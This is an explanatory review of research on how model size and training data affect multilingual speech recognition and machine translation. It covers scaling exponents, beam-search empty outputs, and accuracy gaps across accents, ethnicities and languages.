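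The OWLS project, at Carnegie Mellon University and NVIDIA, trained 13 models on public recordings in 150 languages. Seven models, from 0.25 to 18 billion parameters, used the same 180,000 hours of audio. Five more had 1 billion parameters each and used between about 11,000 and 360,000 hours. The last had 18 billion parameters and used all 360,000 hours. The shared training settings may have suited some sizes better than others.

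On six English test sets, the average WER fell from 12.1% at 0.25 billion parameters to 6.3% at 9 billion. From these two figures we can work out the exponent:

α = ln(6.3 / 12.1) / ln(9 / 0.25) ≈ −0.653 / 3.584 ≈ −0.18

Halving the error at that rate takes about 45 times as many parameters. But a power law fits any two points perfectly, so the calculation can't show whether the real curve bends. A third figure suggests that it does. Chen and colleagues report that the error fell by 11.3% between 2 and 9 billion parameters, which implies an exponent of only about −0.08, compared with about −0.26 below 2 billion. Halving the error would take roughly 15 times the parameters at the rate seen below 2 billion, and about 6,000 times at the rate seen above it. The formula also has no term for errors that no model can remove, so it is likely to be too optimistic for very large models.

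Larger models reduced errors more for rare languages than for English. Chen and colleagues looked at the 50 languages in the FLEURS test set with the least training audio, each with under 35 hours. The average WER for these languages fell from 59% at 1 billion parameters to 45% at 9 billion, while English WER on the same test fell from 9.7% to 8.5%. The absolute gap between the rare languages and English shrank from about 49 points to 37, and the error ratio from about 6.1 to 5.3. This supports their claim that larger models can mitigate bias, at least between languages. But even the 9-billion-parameter model got nearly half the words wrong in these languages, so its transcripts are of little use to most readers.

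The average also combines very different results for individual languages. At 9 billion parameters, the model had an error rate of 18.5% for Swahili but 71.8% for Somali, although each had only about 12 hours of training audio. For Afrikaans, which had 5.5 hours, the error rate rose from 95.7% at 1 billion parameters to 152.2% at 9 billion.

OWLS provides weaker evidence than Whisper's test about unfamiliar recordings. Its training data included material from FLEURS and all six English collections, so the models were tested on new recordings of familiar kinds.

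### Where growth stopped helping

OWLS models improved little when they grew from 9 billion to 18 billion parameters. On clean LibriSpeech, the WER went from 1.9% to 2.0%, and doubling the training audio as well left it at 2.0%. The error rate on a standard Mandarin test stayed at 4.8% throughout, and the Korean error rate fell only from 15.8% to 15.0%. The largest model might have done better with a training recipe made for it, so these results do not establish a limit on accuracy.

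In the OWLS data experiments, adding audio from a new source, YouTube, helped some languages far more than adding more audio of the old kinds. But YouTube also increased the total hours, so the evidence that variety itself helped is less clear-cut. Korean had 1,000 hours and gained almost 11,000 more, so quantity alone might account for its improvement. Dutch went from 1,700 hours to about 2,900, less than double, so variety is the better explanation there.

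Radford and colleagues found a closer link between hours of training audio and Whisper's accuracy. Across languages, its word error rate halved for every sixteenfold increase in a language's audio. Whisper did worse on Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean than their hours predicted. Radford and colleagues suggested that this may be because these languages are distant from the European ones that dominate the data, because the model's way of splitting text suits their scripts badly, or because their data is of lower quality.

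Hours of training data predicted Whisper's results much less well for translation into English than for transcription, partly because some of the data was mislabeled. Whisper had 9,000 hours of data labeled as Welsh speech with English translations, more than it had for French or Spanish, yet its Welsh translations were poor. Most of the recordings were English speech with English captions, and a language detector had mistaken the speech for Welsh.

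In OWLS, the smallest model produced unintelligible output for 9 of 15 languages when translating from English, while the 9-billion-parameter model worked reasonably well for 12. Larger models did not bring a similar improvement in translation from Japanese, which had only one hour of examples.

Quechua, a South American language absent from the training data, is a more extreme case. The smallest model got 36.9% of the characters wrong, and the largest, with 72 times as many parameters, got 41.3% wrong. The larger model did make better use of examples. When Chen and colleagues supplied three transcribed examples with each recording, the largest model's error fell to 28.1%, while the smallest model's fell only to 34.5%.

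Larger models also improved unevenly on speech that switches between languages. Bilingual volunteers read sentences in 12 languages with some words replaced by English ones. The larger models made considerably fewer errors in Portuguese and several other languages written in the Latin alphabet, but not in Chinese.

In Japanese and Taiwanese Mandarin, the same sounds can often be written in several ways. To separate mishearing from misspelling, Chen and colleagues converted all the text to a single phonetic spelling and counted the errors again. By that measure, small models were already good and larger ones improved little. With ordinary spelling, the character error rate for Taiwanese Mandarin fell from 50.2% at 0.25 billion parameters to 19.1% at 9 billion. The gains from scale here therefore came mostly from better spelling.

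### More than a thousand languages in one model

Few of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have even 35 hours of transcribed speech. Omnilingual ASR recognises speech in about 1,600 languages, more than 500 of which had never had a speech recogniser before. Keren and colleagues paid native speakers, through local organisations, to make new recordings in 348 of the system's languages, and collected 3,350 hours, or just under 10 per language.

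Simply adding these hours to the pile would have had little effect, because common languages would still have dominated training. Keren and colleagues therefore changed how often each language came up when the encoder learned from untranscribed audio. Within each source of recordings, they made a language's chance of selection proportional to the square root of its share of the audio:

p(language) ∝ (hours in that language / total hours)^0.5

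If one language has 10,000 hours of recordings and another has 1, ordinary sampling picks the first 10,000 times as often. Sampling in proportion to the square root of the hours reduces this to 100 times, so the model trains on the rare language's few recordings much more often.

For languages outside the 1,600, one version of the system can work from a handful of transcribed examples, as OWLS did with Quechua. Keren and colleagues concede that this does not work as well as full training. They also warn against comparing error rates across their test sets, because some contain only a few speakers per language, recorded in good conditions. A low error rate on such a test is weak evidence that the system will work for other speakers.

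Every added language also takes up some of a model's capacity. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured this competition in 774 training experiments on text language models with up to 8 billion parameters. They fitted the loss for each language with

L = L∞ + A · K^φ / N^α + B · K^ψ / D^β

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of text per language. L∞ is the part of the loss that growth cannot remove, and α and β are positive here. They estimated φ at 0.11 and ψ at −0.04. The positive φ means that more languages need more parameters, while the negative ψ means that each language needs slightly less text of its own because it benefits from the others.

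By this estimate, serving four times as many languages without reducing performance in any of them takes 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text, or about 32% less text per language. Adding parameters reduces competition between languages more than adding text does. The estimate assumes equal amounts of text in every language, which real collections never have. Languages that share a script tend to help each other, but Urdu and Pashto did poorly when paired with any of the other languages tested.

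Larger speech models suffer less from competition between languages, provided that each language has some data to learn from. Small Whisper models trained on many languages and tasks were worse at English than English-only models when both were trained with the same amount of computation on English. The largest multilingual models were better than their English-only counterparts. In OWLS, Chen and colleagues found that recognition of some languages got worse as the 1-billion-parameter model was trained on more data, and they suspected that Chinese was interfering with Cantonese. With the data held at 180,000 hours, raising the parameter count from 1 to 9 billion cut the Cantonese error rate from 43.9% to 30.0%.

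### Several people talking in one room

Whisper's worst results in the robustness test came from recordings of rooms with several speakers. The AMI collection allows a direct comparison of microphone distances because it has the same meetings recorded through headsets and through a single microphone farther away. Switching to the distant microphone added about 31 points to wav2vec's WER and about 20 to Whisper's. However, Whisper's WER on the distant recordings was 2.2 times its headset WER, compared with 1.8 times for wav2vec, because Whisper had reduced errors on close, clear speech by a larger proportion than errors on distant speech.

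A distant microphone picks up echoes and background noise as well as overlapping voices, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the penalty comes from people talking at once. Overlap does cause its own problems for recognisers that write a single stream of text, because there may be no single correct order for the words of two people speaking together. If a training transcript leaves out one of the speakers, the model learns to do the same.

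The claims of human parity in 2016 and 2017 have little bearing on this. Switchboard keeps the two callers on separate channels, and Microsoft gave both its system and its human transcribers short segments from one channel at a time. Xiong and colleagues acknowledged that this separation made the speakers easier to follow. CallHome sometimes has several speakers on one channel, and both the system and the transcribers had error rates nearly twice as high on it as on Switchboard.

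More recent models have improved on meetings. OWLS made fewer errors on six English test sets as its parameter count grew, including the AMI meeting recordings, although AMI was also in its training data. Whisper large-v2 had a word error rate of 36.4% in an ordinary meeting room, even after training on 680,000 hours of audio. Whisper's figures date from 2022, and newer systems may well do better on distant microphones.

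## Six weaknesses of neural translation listed in 2017

*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) listed the weaknesses of neural translation soon after it overtook phrase-based systems. Neural systems did badly on unfamiliar subject matter, needed a lot of training data, and had trouble with rare words and long sentences. Their attention mechanism did not reliably match words to their translations, and searching more widely for the best output made translations worse. The list is a good test of scale because it predates translation models with billions of parameters, so Koehn and Knowles could not have chosen weaknesses based on whether scale would fix them.

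Pang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Salute the Classic*, revisited the list with Llama 2, a family of LLMs. They trained versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters to translate from German to English, and compared them with conventional encoder-decoder models trained only on translations. The two kinds of model differed in number of parameters, training data and design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of these.

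### Unfamiliar subject matter

Koehn and Knowles trained separate German–English systems on law, medicine, software, the Koran and film subtitles, and tested each system on all five. Neural and phrase-based systems did about equally well on the subject they were trained on, but the neural systems did worse on almost all the others. On legal text, the neural system trained on medical documents had a BLEU score of 3.9, while its phrase-based counterpart scored 10.2. The neural systems' errors were also harder to spot. For a subtitle meaning "Look around you", the medical phrase-based system produced the obviously broken "Schaue by dich around", while the neural system trained on the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls", which is fluent but unrelated to the subtitle.

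Llama 2 raised the scores but still translated less accurately outside the subject it was trained on. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on law scored 62.0 on legal text, about 3 points above the conventional model, but training on the Koran instead lowered the score by as much as 40 points. The 13-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher on legal text, at 63.9, but still lost much of its accuracy on other subjects.

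The results for generalist models, trained on all five subjects, matter more in practice because few people would use a translator trained only on the Koran. More parameters helped a single model cover several subjects. On Koran text, the 7-billion-parameter generalist was 1.7 points behind the Koran specialist. At 13 billion parameters, the gap was only 0.3 points, and the generalist beat the specialists on the other four subjects.

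Specialist vocabulary is still a problem for much stronger systems. In the 2025 round of the annual evaluation run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), systems had considerable difficulty with sports and regulatory terms when translating from English into Icelandic, and with technical terms and proper names when translating into Russian (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that the other subjects in that year's WMT test were still considerably harder than software text for a strong system.

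### Training data and rare words

Koehn and Knowles trained neural and phrase-based English–Spanish systems on between 0.4 million and 385.7 million words of translated text. With the smallest amount, the neural system scored 1.6 BLEU and the phrase-based system 16.4. The neural system moved ahead at about 24 million words, and with all the data it scored 31.1 to the phrase-based system's 28.4.

Llama 2 needed far fewer translations. The 7-billion-parameter model did best with 100,000 sentence pairs, and adding millions more made it worse. The 13-billion-parameter model reached its highest BLEU score, 43.6, with 10,000 pairs and fell to 40.0 with 10 million. Pang and colleagues suggest that too many translation examples may disrupt what an LLM has learned from ordinary text. The model therefore still needs data, but mostly ordinary text. Less than 0.005% of Llama 2's training text was Hebrew,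 and its Hebrew translations kept improving as the team added sentence pairs.

Two generations of Tencent's translation models help separate the effect of model size from that of language coverage. *Hy-MT3* (Hunyuan Team, 2026) expanded coverage from 38 to 102 languages while keeping the same three model sizes. LLM judges gave the scores below, which run from 0 to 100 and cover 64 low-resource languages paired with Chinese.

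| Parameters | Hy-MT2 | Hy-MT3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 24.4 | 73.5 |
| 7 billion | 37.8 | 88.4 |
| 30 billion | 63.9 | 91.5 |

Larger models did better in both generations, but the smallest new model beat the largest old one. Tencent may have changed other things between generations, but wider coverage is the most likely reason for such a large gain.

The results for rare words are less clear. In 2017, neural systems already translated 60.1% of words that never appeared in training correctly, compared with 53.2% for phrase-based systems, partly because they split unknown words into familiar pieces. They had more trouble with inflected verbs, and sometimes replaced an unknown verb with a plausible wrong one. One German sentence about police closing in on a man became "police stabbed him". The neural systems also left out more words overall, 3,769 of the 64,379 examined, compared with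 2,274 for the phrase-based system.

Pang and colleagues concluded that LLMs still translate rare words poorly and that the larger Llama 2 model does worse than the smaller one. Their evidence is thin, because only 209 of the words they examined had a frequency of 16 or less. The conventional model translated about 49% of these correctly, the 7-billion-parameter LLM 45% and the 13-billion-parameter LLM 36%. With so few words, the difference between the first two could easily be chance. The drop at 13 billion parameters is larger, but that model was trained on 10,000 sentence pairs and the smaller one on 100,000, so parameter count may not be the cause. On the most common words, both LLMs were more accurate than the conventional model and left out far fewer.

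### Long sentences and word alignment

The neural systems of 2017 translated sentences of up to about 60 word pieces better than phrase-based systems did. Beyond 80 word pieces, their quality fell sharply because their output averaged only about 86% of the proper length.

The weakness on long inputs has largely disappeared. In the 2024 tests, the conventional model's score fell as low as 0.4 BLEU on texts of more than 100 words. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 38.4 on documents of more than 500 words, even though its translation examples were all single sentences. Its original training had included much longer texts, which probably helped more than its number of parameters. WMT now supplies whole documents as source texts.

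Shorter omissions are still common. In 5,000 real-world samples, the Hunyuan Team found omissions or additions in 21.2% of the translations by its 30-billion-parameter Hy-MT2. A new version of the same size reduced that share by 74%, to between 5% and 6%.

The 2017 list also included word alignment. Researchers had hoped that attention, which weights the source words at each step, would show which source word produced which output word. For five of six language directions, the source word with the most attention matched the one chosen by a standard alignment program 72% to 78% of the time. From German to English, the figure was only 14.9%, yet the translations were good. In an example from Llama 2, most of the attention went to the same source word for almost every output token. The mismatch is therefore at least as bad as before, but it matters mainly to people who want to use attention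 to explain a translation.

Pang and colleagues added new problems to the list. The LLMs did poorly on languages that were scarce in their training text. They were also slow, averaging about 30 seconds per translation, compared with 0.3 seconds for a conventional model. Automatic scores had also become a poor guide to quality. On Chinese literary texts, Google Translate had a higher BLEU score than GPT-4 (47.3 to 43.7), but human evaluators rated GPT-4 more than twice as highly.

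The tests had become too easy. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) found that human raters almost always gave the best system for each language at least 90 points out of 100 on the 2024 WMT test. The organisers chose harder texts for 2025, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still reached the top group in 14 of 16 language pairs, while professional human translations did so in only 6 of 15.

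### Why the most probable translation can be empty

A translation model gives a probability to every possible output, but there are too many outputs to check them all. Most systems therefore use beam search, which writes from left to right and keeps only the k most probable partial translations at each step, where k is the beam size. A larger beam usually finds more probable outputs, and in phrase-based systems these also tended to be better translations. In neural systems, Koehn and Knowles found that quality fell beyond a certain beam size, which ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. Quality fell mainly because the translations became too short.

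In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used a search method that always finds the model's most probable translation. Each added word or part of a word lowers a translation's probability, so their program could safely abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. The method is too slow for everyday use. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German.

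| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable output | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate at a time | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. This was almost always true of sentences with more than 40 pieces.

The cause lies in how probabilities multiply. A translation's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces and of the marker that ends it:

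p(translation | source) = p(piece 1) × p(piece 2) × … × p(end)

Suppose a good translation has 20 pieces, and the model gives each a probability of 0.7 because other wordings would also be acceptable. Ignoring the end marker, the translation's probability is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. An empty translation has only one factor, the probability of ending immediately. If that is 0.001, the empty translation is the most probable single output, because the other 99.9% is spread over an enormous number of different wordings. A beam of 5 will usually miss the empty translation, because ending immediately is rarely among the five most probable first steps. A beam of 100 is more likely to keep it.

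Part of the problem comes from label smoothing, a training method many developers use that is designed to stop a model from becoming fully confident in the reference translation. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) estimates that this lowers the probability of each correct piece by about 5 percentage points, and these reductions accumulate over a sentence. The same paper found that empty translations no longer scored highest when the model used different end markers for sentences of different lengths.

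Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfectly trained model could rank bad output highest. They imagine a data set in which each error replaces a good output with one of ten bad ones. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, a bad output becomes the most probable only when errors affect a third of the examples. If a text has 2¹⁰⁰ good versions, as the abstract of a scientific paper might, about one error in 10²⁹ examples is enough. Removing blank examples from the data may not solve this, since *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) points out that a single word followed by the end marker can take the blank's place.

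On this view, the fault lies in searching for the single most probable output. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, reached a similar conclusion after finding that the model's probabilities as a whole reproduced many statistics of real translations well. They recommend an approximation to minimum Bayes risk decoding, which roughly means generating many translations and choosing the one most similar to the rest. This method would rarely choose an empty translation. This is a good argument against exact search, but it does not show that the models are faultless. If they were only reproducing the rate of blanks in their data, using different end markers should not have made the problem disappear.

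### Empty output in larger models

The evidence on model size is mixed. Stahlberg and Byrne found that a larger Transformer ranked the empty translation highest for 25.8% of sentences, half the rate of their main model. But the larger model came from a carefully tuned competition entry, so size was not the only difference.

Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the most probable response of LLaMA, an LLM with 7 billion parameters, to each of 1,000 general instructions instead of translation tasks. The response was empty for 70.7% of them. The figure was 57.7% for a Chinese-to-English translation model less than a twentieth of the size. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the problem clearly persisted at 7 billion parameters.

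Post-training made empty responses much less likely to rank highest. In Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of the same LLaMA model trained further on examples with complete answers, the most probable response was empty for 16% and 7.7% of the prompts, respectively. Some other useless responses replaced the empty ones. Alpaca's most probable response to 46 prompts was a placeholder for "no output", and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt. Empty responses were most common for open-ended questions, which fits the argument that probability spreads thinly over many good answers.

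Yoshida and colleagues say they were the first to run exact search on models of this size, and it is still unknown how today's much larger models rank empty text. Pang and colleagues found that a beam of 5 did better than random sampling, and *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) reports the same result, but neither tested wide beams. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) still lists the "beam search curse" among the limitations of neural translation.

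### Fixing the model or changing the search

Translation software rarely produces a blank translation, because it does not search widely enough to find one. The narrow beam hides the flaw without changing the model's probabilities, so the short translations can return if a developer widens the beam. Length normalisation, which divides a translation's score by its length, also leaves the model unchanged. When Stahlberg and Byrne combined it with exact search, the translations had about the right length, but their BLEU score was 36.4, below the 37.0 from an ordinary beam of 10.

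Different end markers and post-training go further, because they change which output the model ranks highest. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) describes another change that does this, which is to let models give some words a probability of exactly zero. Those models were much less likely to rank an empty translation above the result of beam search. None of these changes to design and training requires a larger model, and only post-training requires extra data, which consists of examples with complete answers.

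Some newer systems no longer choose the final translation by the model's probability. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which LLMs write and refine a pool of candidate translations, then compare them in pairs and vote for the best. This avoids the bias towards short text, but the result now depends on the LLM judges, and a wider search helps only if the score it maximises is a good measure of translation quality. In 2025, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but did considerably worse with human evaluators. Kocmi and colleagues suspect this happened because its developers used automatic quality scores as a training signal. They saw similar drops for other systems, some of which had used such scores in training or to choose among candidates.

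## Error gaps between groups of speakers

A speech recogniser can be much more accurate for one group of speakers than for another, even on the same kind of recording. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), the best-known measurement of this gap, tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, using clips matched by the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate for both groups (27% and 15%) and Apple's the least accurate (45% and 23%), but the ratio between the two groups' error rates was only slightly smaller for Microsoft's system.

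The error rate was highest for Black men, at 41%, compared with 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women. The practical difference is larger than these averages suggest. If a transcript with more than half its words wrong is useless, 23% of the Black speakers' clips produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers' clips.

### Pronunciation, grammar or the microphone

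Either the acoustic model or the language model in these systems could have caused the gap. Koenecke and colleagues found little problem with vocabulary, since each system's vocabulary included 98% to 99% of the words that each group used. They could not inspect the companies' language models, so they tested public ones. GPT-2 predicted the Black speakers' sentences slightly better, with a perplexity (roughly, the number of plausible next words) of 45, compared with 55 for the white speakers' sentences.

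They then looked for short phrases that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said, such as "and my mother was a". On 206 such pairs, the error rate was still about twice as high for Black speakers (13% against 7% for Microsoft's system). Since the words were identical, the researchers concluded that the systems had trouble with pronunciation, rhythm and pitch, probably because the training audio included too few Black speakers.

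Even when both groups say the same words, their recordings may differ in other ways. The Black speakers came from a collection made in North Carolina, Washington and upstate New York, and the white speakers from a separate one made in California. A worse microphone would raise the error rate on the same phrase, and so might a regional accent. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) notes that other researchers raised this objection in 2024 and that audio quality varies in the collection of Black speakers.

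Koenecke and colleagues counted features of African American English in a sample of clips and found that errors rose with the count. Speakers in Rochester, New York, used the fewest such features, and their median error rate was 20%, close to the 15% and 18% at the two Californian sites. In Princeville, North Carolina, where speakers used the most, the median was 38%. Dialect therefore seems to matter, although recording quality could also have differed from town to town.

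Scott and colleagues removed most of the problem by using speakers from one region, recorded under the same conditions. In 2022 they tested four commercial systems on recordings of people reading single words inside a fixed sentence. The average error rate was 20% for African American speakers, 15% for white speakers, 23% for Mexican American speakers and 21% for members of the Yakama Nation. A gap remained, but each group had only four speakers, and IBM's system did equally well for Black and white speakers. Read speech is also much easier to transcribe than conversation, so the 5-point difference between Black and white speakers doesn't show how much of the 16-point gap in the earlier study came from the recordings.

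In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) tested speech recognisers on patients talking with nurses at home. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, an article on automatic note-taking for nurses, Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and two Amazon systems all did significantly worse for Black patients than for white ones, especially on emotional and social language.

*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, November 2026) compared Black speakers with each other instead of with white speakers. It took 10,036 utterances from the collection Koenecke and colleagues had used and isolated one pronunciation feature and one grammatical feature. The pronunciation feature was consonant cluster reduction, as when "test" sounds like "tes". The grammatical feature was the null copula, which leaves out "is" or "are", as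 in "she happy".

In all five recognisers tested, utterances with a null copula had error rates 9.7 to 13.6 points higher than utterances that kept the verb. A reduced consonant cluster added at most 3.2 points and mainly affected the word that contained it. When an utterance had both features, their effects roughly added up.

This is compatible with the 2020 finding that pronunciation was to blame, because a feature can cause many errors where it occurs and still contribute little to the total. Speakers reduce consonant clusters far more often than they drop "is". Koenecke and colleagues had already noticed that "he a pastor" was much less predictable to GPT-2 than "he's a pastor", with perplexities of 305 and 67.

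The new estimates also have problems. The effect of grammar may be too high, because Mojarad and Tang marked only these two features, and someone who drops "is" may use other dialect features in the same sentence. The effect of pronunciation may be too low, because the software that detected reduced clusters agreed with one human annotator on 64% of cases and with the other on only 41%. Random labelling mistakes usually make an effect look smaller.

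Two of their comparisons test the effect of scale. Wav2vec 2.0 had an overall error rate of 47.9% with 95 million parameters and 42.1% with 317 million, using the same training data, but its penalty for a null copula rose from 11.1 to 13.0 points. A recogniser built with Kaldi, an older toolkit, had an overall error rate of 56.4% with 250 hours of training audio and 55.3% with 2,500 hours, while its penalty rose from 9.7 to 13.6 points. Either increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign that scale reduced the penalty. All these models are small by current standards, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

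### Sixteen releases in four years

Metzger and colleagues looked for a trend across 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025. They divided four collections of accented English, which the systems' developers had not used as benchmarks, into eight data sets. For each data set, they subtracted the error rate for a standard accent, usually mainstream American English, from the rate for the minority accent with the highest average error rate. This gap, averaged over the 16 systems, ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese-accented English.

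They then computed the rank correlation between release date and the size of the gap, which would be −1 if every release had a smaller gap than the one before and 0 if there were no trend. The decline was statistically significant in only two data sets, one of British and Irish accents (−0.75) and one of scripted English by speakers of six other languages (−0.60). In the second, the best system for Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points. In the British and Irish set, the gap grew again over the last few releases and ended at 9.2 points, its average for the whole period.

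The other six results are weaker evidence than they may seem. With 16 systems, a correlation must be at least about 0.5 in size to be significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate decline. One data set has only 22 recordings of spontaneous speech, and its American control is a single recording by one of the researchers.

The largest setback came with Meta's MMS. On short English sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, its error rate was 65 percentage points higher than that of Whisper large-v2, released five months earlier. On a second list of such sentences, it was 45 points higher.

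Metzger and colleagues took every pair of systems in which the later one did worse and averaged the increase in error. The average was 14.1 points for the first Nkore data set, compared with 2.7 for mainstream American English. The minority accent had the larger average in all eight data sets, and the difference was significant in six.

Some of this is arithmetic, because if a new system makes 50% more errors for everybody, a 20% error rate rises by 10 points and a 4% rate by 2. Choosing the worst-served accent in each set also favours accents that had at least one very bad result. The collection with the Nkore recordings has 102 non-native speakers from 21 language backgrounds, about five per language, so a few voices can strongly affect the results. The figures do show that developers let recognition of some accents get much worse without noticing or without minding, but not that each setback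 was proportionally larger for minority accents.

Release date is also a poor proxy for scale. MMS is newer than Whisper large-v2, but it has fewer parameters, and its developers wanted to cover more languages rather than improve English. The OWSM models, four of the 16, came from a project to reproduce Whisper with public data. Omnilingual ASR, the last system in the series, was also built mainly to cover more languages. A drop in accuracy on accented English from one of these releases to the next is therefore evidence about developers' priorities, and only indirect evidence about the effect of more data or parameters.

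A fairer test of technical progress would track the best system available at each date. The lowest available error rate for any one accent can't go up, because people can keep using an older open model, so the 65-point setback would not appear in that series. But the best system on average need not be the best for a given accent. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, from 2025, did very well on the standard English benchmarks, but its error rate on one set of Nkore-accented sentences was 6.7 points higher than that of the first large Whisper, from 2022. Canary-Qwen transcribed "the salt shaker is empty" as "the sword sheikah is empty". Speakers seldom choose the recogniser themselves, since a bank or a hospital chooses it for them, probably based on overall accuracy.

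### Larger models in the same family

Comparing different sizes of one model family avoids some of these problems. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine models on about 16,400 utterances from Common Voice, whose volunteers can state their accent, and 26,470 from Fair-Speech, Meta's collection of Americans reading from a shared set of prompts. The table shows the error ratio between the worst- and best-served groups for three model families. The accent figures are from Common Voice and the others from Fair-Speech.

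| Model | Ethnicity | Accent | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 4.04 | 3.23 | 1.79 | 1.98 |
| Whisper medium | 3.28 | 3.15 | 1.42 | 2.44 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 3.13 | 5.34 | 1.33 | 2.25 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 3.68 | 2.72 | 2.42 | 2.60 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 3.03 | 1.82 | 2.18 | 2.30 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 2.53 | 3.30 | 1.53 | 2.15 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 2.28 | 3.74 | 1.59 | 1.71 |

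The ethnicity ratio fell with size in every family, but Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine models. For Whisper, the ratio compares Black speakers with Asian speakers, the best-served group. The difference between Black and white speakers shrank much more:

| Model | Black WER | White WER | Absolute gap (points) | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 41.6% | 26.3% | 15.3 | 1.58 |
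| Whisper small | 18.6% | 10.5% | 8.1 | 1.77 |
| Whisper medium | 12.4% | 9.8% | 2.6 | 1.26 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 11.0% | 3.0% | 8.0 | 3.67 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 | 3.03 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 11.7% | 4.9% | 6.8 | 2.38 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 13.4% | 10.0% | 3.5 | 1.35 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 12.1% | 7.6% | 4.5 | 1.60 |

Whisper small and medium were trained on the same data, so medium's improvement over small probably comes from its additional parameters and computation. The gap between Black and white speakers narrowed on both measures, almost entirely because medium made fewer errors for Black speakers. In large-v3, which has more parameters and was trained on far more audio, the remaining gap is within the margin of error.

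Whisper large-v3's similar error rates for Black and white speakers are the best evidence that scale can reduce a racial gap, but they partly reflect unusually poor results for white speakers. The model got 9.4% of white speakers' words wrong, compared with 3.3% of Asian speakers' words. On the same recordings, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B got 2.8% of white speakers' words wrong.

Ginjala and colleagues tested whether an LLM decoder, trained mostly on standard written English, would widen racial gaps. They concluded that it does not, because Granite-Speech-8B, which has an LLM decoder, had a lower ethnicity ratio than any Whisper model. Their figures for Black and white speakers alone make this conclusion less certain, because all five models with LLM decoders had a larger gap and a larger ratio than Whisper large-v3.

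Granite's results also depend on which groups are compared. The larger model had a lower ratio across all ethnic groups but a larger gap between Black and white speakers, though the change in that gap was small enough to be due to chance.

### Gender, age and too few speakers

On Fair-Speech, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B got 6.8% of men's words wrong and 3.1% of women's. On Common Voice it got 8.0% wrong for both. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that the voice itself affects accuracy, and that this effect is visible with the shared prompts of Fair-Speech but hidden by the varied sentences in Common Voice. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) suggests instead that the gap may come from which men and women took part, because some subgroups in Fair-Speech have too few speakers and other studies find that recognisers do only somewhat worse for men, nowhere near twice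 as badly.

The age results support this explanation. On the same recordings, people aged 46 to 65 had the highest error rate of any age group with Whisper large-v3 (11.4%) and the lowest with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (2.8%). *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* says there is no obvious reason for a recogniser to do better or worse for one group of middle-aged adults than for another, and treats such differences in Fair-Speech as a likely sign that the dataset is poorly balanced. On Common Voice, large-v3 did worst for people in their twenties (13.4%) and best for people in their forties (7.4%).

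Results by first language are even less stable. Whisper small's error rate was 14.3% for native French speakers and 1.0% for native Filipino speakers, a ratio of about 15. With the best group's error rate so low, a few more mistakes would change the ratio a lot. Native English speakers did worse than most other language groups, which Ginjala and colleagues attribute to the high proportion of Black and Native American speakers among them.

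The margins of error don't fully reflect this problem because they come from repeatedly resampling utterances. This method treats ten sentences from one person like one sentence from each of ten people, so it understates the uncertainty when a group's utterances come from only a few people. The racial comparison has the same weakness, although other researchers have found a gap of this kind in separate recordings.

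### Inserted words and Indian accents

Whisper's accent ratio stayed about the same from small to medium and then jumped from 3.15 to 5.34 in large-v3. Nearly all of the jump comes from Indian-accented English, on which large-v3 had a higher error rate than a model with less than a sixth of its parameters:

| Whisper model | Indian-accent WER | Inserted words | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | 17.6% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
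| medium | 13.2% | 1.5% | 11.7% |
| large-v3 | 19.0% | 9.6% | 9.4% |

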